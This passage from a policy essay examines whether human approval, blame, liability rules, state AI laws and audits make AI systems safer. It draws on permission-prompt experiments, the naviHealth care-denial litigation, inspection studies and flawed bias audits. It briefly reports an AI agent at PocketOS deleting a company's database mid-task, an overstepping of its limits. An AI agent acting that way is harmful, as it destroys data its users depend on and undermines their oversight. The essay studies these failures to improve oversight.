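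One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the blame fell on them. An engineer who reads a permission prompt can be in a similar position, because he sees the command the agent is about to send but not whose bookings it would delete.

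Elish drew her concept from a small number of accidents, so it describes something that can happen but not how often it does. Operators also sometimes deserve the blame, as when an engineer approves a plainly labelled deletion of a customer's data without reading it. But in Anthropic's experiment, 86 per cent of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. When so many people make the same mistake, the way the request reaches them is probably a large part of the cause. A court that sees only one engineer's approval in a company's log can't make that comparison and may conclude that the engineer was unusually negligent.

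Ben Green made a similar criticism of the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms public bodies use. He cites research suggesting that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask, since they follow bad recommendations, override good ones and get little reliable help from explanations. He concludes that the policies offer a false sense of security, which makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people operating them.

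The first step is easier to test than the second, which depends on what agencies would have done without the policy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports the first step for AI agents. In its experiment, 36 people programmed with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They ran general checks that could not reveal the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. The sample is small, and participants were judging an agent's output rather than approving commands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, a limitation that also applies to Anthropic's and Yan's experiments.

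Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and to submit this justification to public review. He does not conclude that people should leave everything to the algorithm. He wrote about governments, but a company could apply his standard to itself.

### Reviewers judged by their agreement

A reviewer who notices an error must also be free to act on it. The American company naviHealth sold health insurers a tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. It predicts a discharge date by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage (the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people), bought naviHealth in 2020.

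In an investigation of the tool reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, which had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a naviHealth medical director had concluded, citing the prediction, that she no longer qualified for care. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars.

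So a human had reviewed the case and was formally able to disagree. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool was only a guide and did not determine coverage. STAT later reported that staff were under pressure to follow it. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which summarises the series, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted, and employees who did not keep closely to its predictions risked losing their jobs. Health Care Uncovered's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* quotes STAT's finding that internal documents set this target for 2023.

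Suppose the algorithm predicts 15 days for each of 1,000 patients, or 15,000 days in total, and the target allows 150 more. If careful reviewers find that 100 of the patients each need another 5 days, they add 500 days, 350 more than the target allows. They can meet the target only by sending most of those patients home too early or by shortening other patients' stays. The target therefore measures reviewers by how closely they agree with the tool they are supposed to check.

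Patients and families have sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a proposed class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survive. The question is whether UnitedHealth followed its insurance documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show that the additional denials were wrong.

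In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who make recommendations on such care, including medical directors. It also ordered the company to produce its internal AI Review Board's documents on oversight of the tool. A doctor's signature on a denial looks like a human decision. These documents may show how free the doctor was to decide otherwise, which a log of the algorithm's predictions and the doctors' approvals could not show.

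The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August, the two sides were still arguing over the company's defences (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### When approval does work

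Defenders of human approval can reply that these are examples of approval done badly. In their view, approval works if requests are rare, the person understands what she is approving, and she can refuse without being punished.

Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work, which allows a partial test of the reply. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. Plans are written in ordinary language and come up far less often than requests to run a command. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent has not started yet. People evidently read plans and feel free to turn them down, as we would expect if the reply is right.

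But users may reject a plan simply because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the 39 per cent shows that people are paying attention, but not how much harm they prevent. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. The study compared four ways of overseeing agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. The agent took problematic actions less often when people supervised it through a plan. However, planning did not improve people's success in stopping such actions to the same degree once they were visible.

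A person who approves an agent's plan does not see the steps the agent improvises later. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database after it ran into an unexpected credential mismatch. A plan written at the start would not have mentioned the deletion, so the founder could have read every word of the plan and still approved it.

Automatic checks can reduce the number of approval requests, which should help. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many decisions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe, so a check should limit how many it passes on. Yet even the testers who saw the dangerous command early in Anthropic's experiment refused it only about 17 per cent of the time.

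Better information may matter more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. At the software firm, the request to "remove unused volumes" might then have read "permanently delete a car-rental customer's live bookings", which the engineer would have needed no special vigilance to refuse.

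Yan's experiment gives a reason not to leave every such decision to a person, even when the request is clear. In a second group, of 44 people, an AI model screened the actions first and flagged the doubtful ones for the participant to decide. It flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, but the participants then approved 46 per cent of them. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, all seven would have been stopped, but so would three of the eleven actions that the task required.

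A third group, of 35 people, could set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer such actions overall than the group that decided everything case by case. A "never" rule for private information would not have hindered the task, which did not require any. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling did not indicate how well they were protected.

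A firm can test whether its approvals work by occasionally showing its engineers a harmless fake request that looks dangerous, as Anthropic's vendor did. If they refuse 27 out of 30, the firm has some evidence that approval prevents harm there. If they refuse only 4, it should use a hard limit or an automatic check instead, and it has good reason not to blame the next engineer who clicks "approve".

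## Whether the prospect of blame makes AI decisions safer

Punishing an engineer for approving a bad command does not recover the lost data, but it may make the next engineer read commands more carefully. This deterrent effect is the main argument against sharply separating accountability from risk reduction. If people take more care to avoid harm when they expect to answer for it, a tool that only helps hold them accountable can still prevent failures.

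The argument that the prospect of blame makes AI decisions safer has four premises: somebody detects the failure and traces it to the actor, the consequences matter to the actor, the actor can lower the risk, and lowering the risk is the easiest way to avoid blame. Logs support the first premise by making failures easier to trace, but they can undermine the last, because good records may protect a company with less effort than a real precaution would.

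### One log under different rules

The software firm in the earlier example has a 2 per cent chance each year of a failure that does $10 million of harm, of which the firm bears 60 per cent (*b* = 0.6). For $50,000 a year it can buy a safeguard that halves the chance of failure, such as a separate database for customers' records. The safeguard lowers the firm's expected annual cost from failure from $120,000 to $60,000. That saving is more than the price, so the firm buys the safeguard.

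Now suppose the firm keeps a complete log, and courts and customers treat the log as a sign of responsible conduct. The firm's share of the harm falls to 0.2 whether or not it took any precautions. Its expected cost from harm is $40,000 a year without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. The firm will not spend $50,000 to save $20,000, so expected harm stays at $200,000 a year instead of falling to $100,000.

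Suppose instead that courts and customers read the log to find out what precautions the firm took. The firm bears 80 per cent of the harm if it took none, and 10 per cent if it bought the safeguard. It then expects to pay $160,000 a year without the safeguard and $60,000 with it ($10,000 for failures and $50,000 for the safeguard), so it buys the safeguard.

| Effect of the log on blame | Firm's yearly cost without the safeguard | Firm's yearly cost with it, including the price | Firm's choice | Expected harm |
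|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | $120,000 | $110,000 | Buys | $100,000 |
| Log excuses the firm regardless of care | $40,000 | $70,000 | Does not buy | $200,000 |
| Log reveals how careful the firm was | $160,000 | $60,000 | Buys | $100,000 |

In general, the firm buys the safeguard if

(*p*₀*b*₀ − *p*₁*b*₁) × *L* > *c*

where *p*₀ and *b*₀ are the chance of failure and the firm's share of the harm without the safeguard, *p*₁ and *b*₁ are the same quantities with it, and *c* is the price. If the share is the same either way, the firm buys only when *b* is above *c* ÷ [(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*], which is 0.5 here. A log that lowers *b* from 0.6 to 0.55 for everyone does no harm in this example, but one that lowers it to 0.45 costs the public the safeguard.

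Rewarding care can also lead a firm to overspend on safeguards. With shares of 0.8 and 0.1, the safeguard saves the firm $150,000 a year but prevents only $100,000 of harm, so the firm would still buy it for $120,000. The people affected would be safer, but the same money might have prevented more harm elsewhere.

### Where deterrence breaks down

The firm's share of 0.6 assumes that the customer traces every failure to the firm. If the customer traces only three out of four, the share falls to 0.45, the safeguard saves the firm $45,000, and the firm no longer buys it. A log that lets the customer trace the remaining failures would restore the incentive, but the firm usually controls the log. Australia might never have learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal if OpenAI had not reported it, and a company that expects heavy punishment has a reason to hide such a discovery. The penalty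 for hiding a failure therefore has to be heavier than the penalty for reporting one.

The firm must also have enough to lose. If it has reserves of $4 million, it can lose no more than that, even if a failure leads to a bill of $6 million. Halving the chance of failure then saves it $40,000 a year, which is again less than the safeguard's price. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Insurance restores the incentive only if the premium depends on whether the firm has the safeguard. A manager who expects to change jobs within a year may have the same weak incentive, since he will be gone before most failures happen.

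Blame reduces risk only when it falls on someone who can do something about that risk. If the software firm punishes the engineer who approved "remove unused volumes", his successor will see the same uninformative prompt and can be more careful only by refusing more requests of every kind. Blaming the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone is therefore ineffective as well as unfair.

The hardest premise to satisfy is that lowering the risk is the cheapest way to avoid blame. Suppose that for $5,000 a year the firm could produce records that make it look careful without buying the safeguard. If everyone believed them, the firm would bear 10 per cent of the harm, and its yearly cost would be $20,000 plus the $5,000, well below the $60,000 for real care. If a court sees through such records in a share *q* of cases and then makes the firm bear 80 per cent, the cost becomes

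$25,000 + $140,000 × *q*

which reaches $60,000 when *q* is 0.25. Real care is therefore the cheaper choice only if courts detect the imitation more than a quarter of the time. Power's account of defensive organisations gives reason to expect many of them to try the cheaper way, though not necessarily with any intention to deceive. A compliance department can sincerely believe that its approval records show care.

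### Negligence and strict liability

Two long-standing legal rules resemble the cases in the example. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if a court finds they took less care than they should have. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accident losses. He set aside the cost of lawsuits, people's dislike of risk and the question of who ought to bear the loss.

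In this theory, both strict liability and negligence can lead to the right amount of care. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is $200,000 a year. With it, the expected harm is $100,000 and the safeguard costs $50,000, for a total of $150,000. Under strict liability, the firm bears all of these costs, so it chooses the safeguard. Under negligence, a well-informed court would find a firm without the safeguard careless and charge it for the full harm, so the firm spends $50,000 to avoid an expected bill of $200,000.

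Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. Suppose another customer would earn the firm $70,000 a year after paying for the safeguard, but would still cause $100,000 a year in expected harm to other people. A careful firm would take the customer under negligence, because it pays nothing for that harm, but would decline under strict liability, because it would expect to lose $30,000 a year. Under negligence, a firm that is careful in every deployment can therefore still deploy too many agents, because it doesn't pay for the failures that remain.

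This problem is smaller when the people at risk are the firm's own customers and understand the danger, since they can demand a lower price or go elsewhere. The car-rental business may be in that position, but the people waiting at its counter are not. Strict liability also has drawbacks. It may discourage an AI system that does more good than harm if the maker is charged for every injury but not paid when the system saves strangers from harm.

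The value of an audit trail in court also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, proof of diligence does not reduce the damages a firm owes, so a tool that only produces such proof loses most of its legal value, though the log still helps to establish whose agent caused the harm. Under negligence, the record of precautions can decide the case, and the result depends on how well the court reads it. If judges ask what the engineer could see and what access the agent had, firms have a reason to improve both, but if judges accept the mere existence of an approval procedure, firms only have a reason to install one.

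### Effort moves to what others can measure

Even a firm that wants fewer failures has to decide what to reward its staff for. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. The employer may then do better with a fixed salary, provided the employee would do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. One of their examples is a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

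Suppose an engineer at the software firm has ten hours a week for safety. Each weekly hour she spends restricting what agents can reach prevents $8,000 of expected harm a year, and each hour she spends completing approval records prevents $2,000. At first, she chooses to spend seven hours on restrictions and three on records, which prevents $62,000 of expected harm a year. The firm then offers a bonus for complete records, because it can count those. She switches to two hours on restrictions and eight on records, which prevents only $32,000. Expected harm therefore rises by $30,000 a year, even though the records are more complete.

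The model does not imply that record-keeping always displaces safety work. If good records make dangerous access easier to find, rewarding record-keeping also helps safety work. Logs that an agent's software writes automatically take hardly any of the engineer's time, so the problem arises mostly with governance work that people do by hand, such as reviews, attestations and approvals. An employer can also measure the neglected safety work, for example by counting how many agents hold keys to live customer data.

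Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the hard-to-measure ones to another. A firm could leave the records to a compliance officer and let the engineer concentrate on access. This protects the engineer's time, but it works only if the engineer has the authority to take away a key when the compliance officer's records show that an agent doesn't need it.

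### When having to answer improves judgement

These models assume that people calculate. Psychologists have tested more directly whether people think better when they expect to explain themselves. In the standard review of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) cite 190 works and examine when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

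All three happen. According to the review, accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking if people learn about it before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask, and more concerned with how people reached the decision than with a particular result. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" have this effect, and that most forms do not improve judgement. He added that people must respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

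These conditions matter because people who know what the audience wants to hear can say it without thinking the question through, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own favour. Someone who has not yet decided and cannot guess the audience's views has to consider objections from several sides.

Many uses of AI fail these conditions. NaviHealth's staff, who reviewed nursing-home stays, knew what their employer wanted, because it set a target for how closely the stays should match the algorithm's predictions. When someone reads an engineer's log after a deletion, the engineer has already made the decision, and everyone knows that it turned out badly. An ordinary permission prompt records a click but does not require a reason. A firm could come closer to meeting the conditions by telling its engineers that each week a knowledgeable colleague from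 another project will pick a few approvals and ask the engineers how they decided. This is unlikely to help if the engineers cannot see what a command does.

In the psychological experiments, people accountable for process expect to explain their reasoning to someone, whereas in a company such accountability may mean only that every box on a form is ticked. Without this distinction, the preference for questions about process would seem to conflict with the safety research, in which attention to process often produces paperwork. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts also warns that accountability can change either how people think or merely what they say they think. A written justification in an audit trail records what somebody was willing to say, and its reader cannot always tell whether the thinking came before the decision.

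Evidence from working professionals suggests caution about applying the laboratory results to companies. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than what was most accurate. A later review, Hall (2015), lists other harmful effects linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. These findings show that more accountability does not always mean better decisions, though they do not show that harmful effects are more common than helpful ones.

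In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. The aid was much simpler than today's AI agents, and participants could check it against other instruments.

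The testers in Anthropic's experiment also knew they were being evaluated, though not on which behaviour, and most still approved the dangerous command. The experiment had no comparison group of testers who were not being evaluated, so it cannot show what effect accountability had. It does suggest that knowing in general that they are being evaluated is not enough to make people read permission prompts.

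### What workplace inspections achieved

The best comparable evidence about organisations comes from factories and other dangerous workplaces. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not chosen. Random selection matters because many inspections target workplaces with recent accidents or safety complaints, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if no inspector comes.

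In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries a year and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The improvement appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in the firms' own logs, because inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs. According to Levine, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator had fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The plants were recording more of the injuries that happened. A company that improves its AI logs may likewise seem to become more dangerous, so its logged failures alone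 are not enough to judge whether a governance tool works.

The trial was not perfectly random. According to a Department of Labor review, the researchers did not know which firms had been in the regulator's draw, so they had to pick a comparison group by industry, region and similar features. The review rates the causal evidence as "moderate", though it found that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

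The same researchers later studied a federal programme, run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), that chose workplaces for inspection by an actual lottery. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 per cent over the inspection year and the following three years. Arnold Ventures calls this highly suggestive but not strong evidence, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if inspections did nothing.

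That figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces and also visited 24 per cent of the others within the next three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate in the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most.

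Inspections therefore seem to reduce harm, but not necessarily through fear of blame. Inspectors can fine firms, but they can also point out missed hazards and require repairs. Levine suggests that firms may comply better after a visit because they fix what led to a violation, learn from the inspector or become more aware of safety. He also notes that the California study does not measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that inspectors never visit, which is what deterrence is mostly about.

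Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, comes closer to measuring deterrence. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a threshold, $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces just above and just below the threshold were much alike except for the publicity, so Johnson compared the neighbours of the two groups. Publicity about one workplace led its neighbours to break fewer safety rules and have fewer injuries, although no inspector had told them what to fix. He estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

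In his 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson reports that a press release reduced violations by 73 per cent at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Only areas with strong unions showed this improvement, and he detected no change where workers had little power. He thinks employers in the unionised areas feared how their workers might use the news, for example to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

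This is probably the most useful finding for AI, because it shows that deterrence depends on someone being able to act on the information. A large corporate customer that learns of a supplier's deleted databases can cancel its contract. Job applicants wrongly rejected by a screening program usually don't know one another and have no contract to cancel. Publishing incident reports may therefore make companies more careful with their clients' data than with job applications.

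### What three state laws reward

Lawmakers can decide whether a company gets credit for causing little harm, taking precautions or having documents. Three American states have recently passed AI laws that differ on this.

Texas gives the broadest defences. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which has applied since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, mostly those intended to cause harm, such as deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, so the people harmed cannot sue under them. An accidental deletion of bookings would not normally break them.

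The act presumes that a person used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebuts this. The presumption requires no precautions or documents. It may matter less than it seems, since the prohibitions depend mostly on intention and do not mention reasonable care.

A separate defence protects a defendant who discovers a violation through, for example, testing, feedback from others, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises this as a safe harbour for companies that substantially comply with the framework, but the enacted wording is narrower because it also requires the defendant to discover the violation through the review. On that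 reading, a company that has adopted the framework but has found no violation gets no protection from this clause.

The difference affects companies' incentives. A defence for adopting a framework encourages companies to produce documents, while a defence for finding their own violations encourages them to look. Looking is a real precaution, and the second defence makes it less risky for a company to record what it finds. But the clause doesn't expressly require the company to correct the violation, and it applies whether or not anyone was harmed.

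The Texas act also gives a company 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general sends it a notice. If the company corrects the violation, documents how it did so, changes its internal policies where necessary and confirms this in writing, the attorney general cannot sue. This encourages companies to fix violations, which may protect the next person, but it gives them little reason to act before a notice arrives, because a company that corrects a violation in time pays no penalty for it. The penalty for each violation that a company cannot correct is between $80,000 and $200,000.

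California considered a much stronger defence and then dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the state's bill SB 813, explains that a private certificate would have given a company civil immunity for harm caused by the certified AI. In the terms of the example, *b* would have been close to zero for those claims. Demanding certificate conditions could have led the company to buy one safeguard, but those claims would then have given it no reason to pay for another. Whether a market for such certificates would keep the conditions demanding is a separate dispute about auditors.

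The governor signed a different version on 9 September 2026. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues over harm from AI, the fact that a company was audited under a standard identified by this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and creates neither a defence nor a presumption. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill.

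Courts will determine what the California clause rewards. The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so a court could give a company some credit merely for commissioning one. A court could also ask what the auditor examined, what problems the report described and whether the company fixed them before the harm occurred. The software firm would have a reason to buy its safeguard if courts asked these questions, but otherwise perhaps only a reason to buy an audit.

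The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit but gives companies no defence for passing it. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest AI models. From 2028 these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an independent auditor each year to check that they do. The law does not apply to a small firm that only uses an agent built on such a model.

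A company counts as complying with the Illinois act if it follows federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, including on outside audits. This protects it against a claim that it broke the act, but an injured person can still sue under other laws because the act expressly leaves the duties and remedies in those laws in place.

The Illinois penalties depend more on documents and precautions than on outcomes. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, skipping the audit, failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own safety plan. Making the plan binding gives the company a reason to follow it, but also a reason to promise less in it, because a vague promise is easier to keep than a promise to stop a model's release at a measured level of danger. The act limits this by listing the topics a plan must cover, but the company chooses its own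 thresholds and mitigations.

The largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have these duties. The act is meant to prevent catastrophes, including incidents that cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that expected to pay only the penalty would bear no more than a thousandth of that damage. Most of the financial deterrent will therefore have to come from customers, investors and the ordinary lawsuits that the act leaves in place. The auditor's published findings may help either side in those lawsuits.

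## Whether audits and certificates create false assurance

The AI laws in California and Illinois rely on outside auditors, so their effect depends partly on whether a company that passes an audit is actually safer. An audit could also leave people worse off than no audit at all. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A passed audit does not track the risk that people care about.
2. The people who rely on the audit read it as though it did.
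3. They then take fewer other precautions or use the system more.
4. The added harm exceeds the harm that the audit prevented.

Researchers speak of "audit washing" when an audit lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it. This leaves people worse off than no audit only if all four steps hold. If the audit misses the risk but convinces nobody, it only wastes money. If it convinces people but they behave as before, they are misinformed but suffer no extra harm. If each step is 70 per cent likely given the steps before it, the conclusion is only 24 per cent likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

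### DNA software and a standard with gaps

Forensic laboratories in the United States use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse samples that contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters the data and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed with how probable it is if he did not. Prosecutors can present this number to a jury. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 American laboratories use it.

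Each forensic laboratory must test DNA analysis software before using it on real cases, which amounts to an internal audit. Since 2020 a national standard, ASB 018, has set out what the test should cover. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) checked test reports against this standard. They found five in a public repository, all about the program STRmix. They could read all five as compliant, yet the tests fell short of the standard's own aims, from the choice of what to test to how the laboratories reported the results.

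The standard aims to test the whole process, including the analyst. Two laboratories instead gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst with a real crime sample does not know. Analysts often get this number wrong. In one report from New York City, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of those cases the software wrongly suggested that real contributors were not in the sample. The New York laboratory said a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and run the software again, but it had not tested whether analysts do.

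The standard also expects laboratories to set limits on the software's use, for example by excluding samples with more contributors than it can handle. None of the five reports used the failures it recorded to set such limits. Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which often asks laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a subject, something they can do with little or no testing. Limits were useful in two federal cases, where judges excluded the software's results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory had tested.

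Defenders of the standard could object that Jin and colleagues deliberately chose the most permissive reading of every requirement, and that a strict inspector might have failed some of the reports. Only one of the five reports claims to comply with ASB 018, and three are older than the standard. The country probably has about 100 such reports, so these five may not be typical. The study also doesn't identify anyone who was convicted with the help of faulty DNA results. But it does show that a laboratory can plausibly claim compliance without having tested how its own analysts use the software, even though the result in court depends on what those analysts do.

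### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule, the rule of thumb that pymetrics used to test its algorithms. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

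Few employers publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the documents of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Employers judge this for themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The paper calls this "null compliance". Employers with bad results may also be the least likely to publish, because a low ratio could help someone sue them under federal discrimination law.

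Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting the published documents and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, although an audit contains many ratios and most of them were above 0.8. The public would know nothing about these disparities without the law, which is a point in its favour.

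Ratios above 0.8 are less reassuring than they look, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the most successful group has a selection rate of 50 per cent, and the tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black. The impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Now add 50 applicants of unrecorded race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

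Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits where they had enough data. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Pooling can hide discrimination even when the data is complete. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge different positions as well. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs:

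| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Office job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for women in the warehouse and for men in the office, but an audit that pools the two shows no difference between men and women. An employer may also rely on an audit that contains none of its own data.

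The auditor may use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and another in which the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither result has any clear relation to how the tool treats real applicants.

The city's own checks missed most of these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of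 the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

### Faults inside the audit itself

Faulty auditing software can also produce a wrong result, even when the standard is sound and the data are complete. Developers often measure the safety of AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. To check whether a benchmark measures what it should, researchers rephrase its questions, which should leave the score about the same, and then change the questions' meaning, which for many benchmarks should change the score. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own software for running such checks, using five safety benchmarks and two small open models. They found several faults that a reader could not have detected from the published numbers.

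The CrowS-Pairs benchmark contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Mistral-7B chose the more stereotypical sentence almost every time, but its score of 0.99 looked like nearly perfect fairness because the software had counted that sentence as the correct answer.

In another case, the software relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program never read the new labels. It therefore compared each question with an identical copy, which made the model look more stable than it was. While fixing this, Li and colleagues introduced a fault on a different benchmark that made the model appear completely unaffected by rephrasing. They found this fault only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores.

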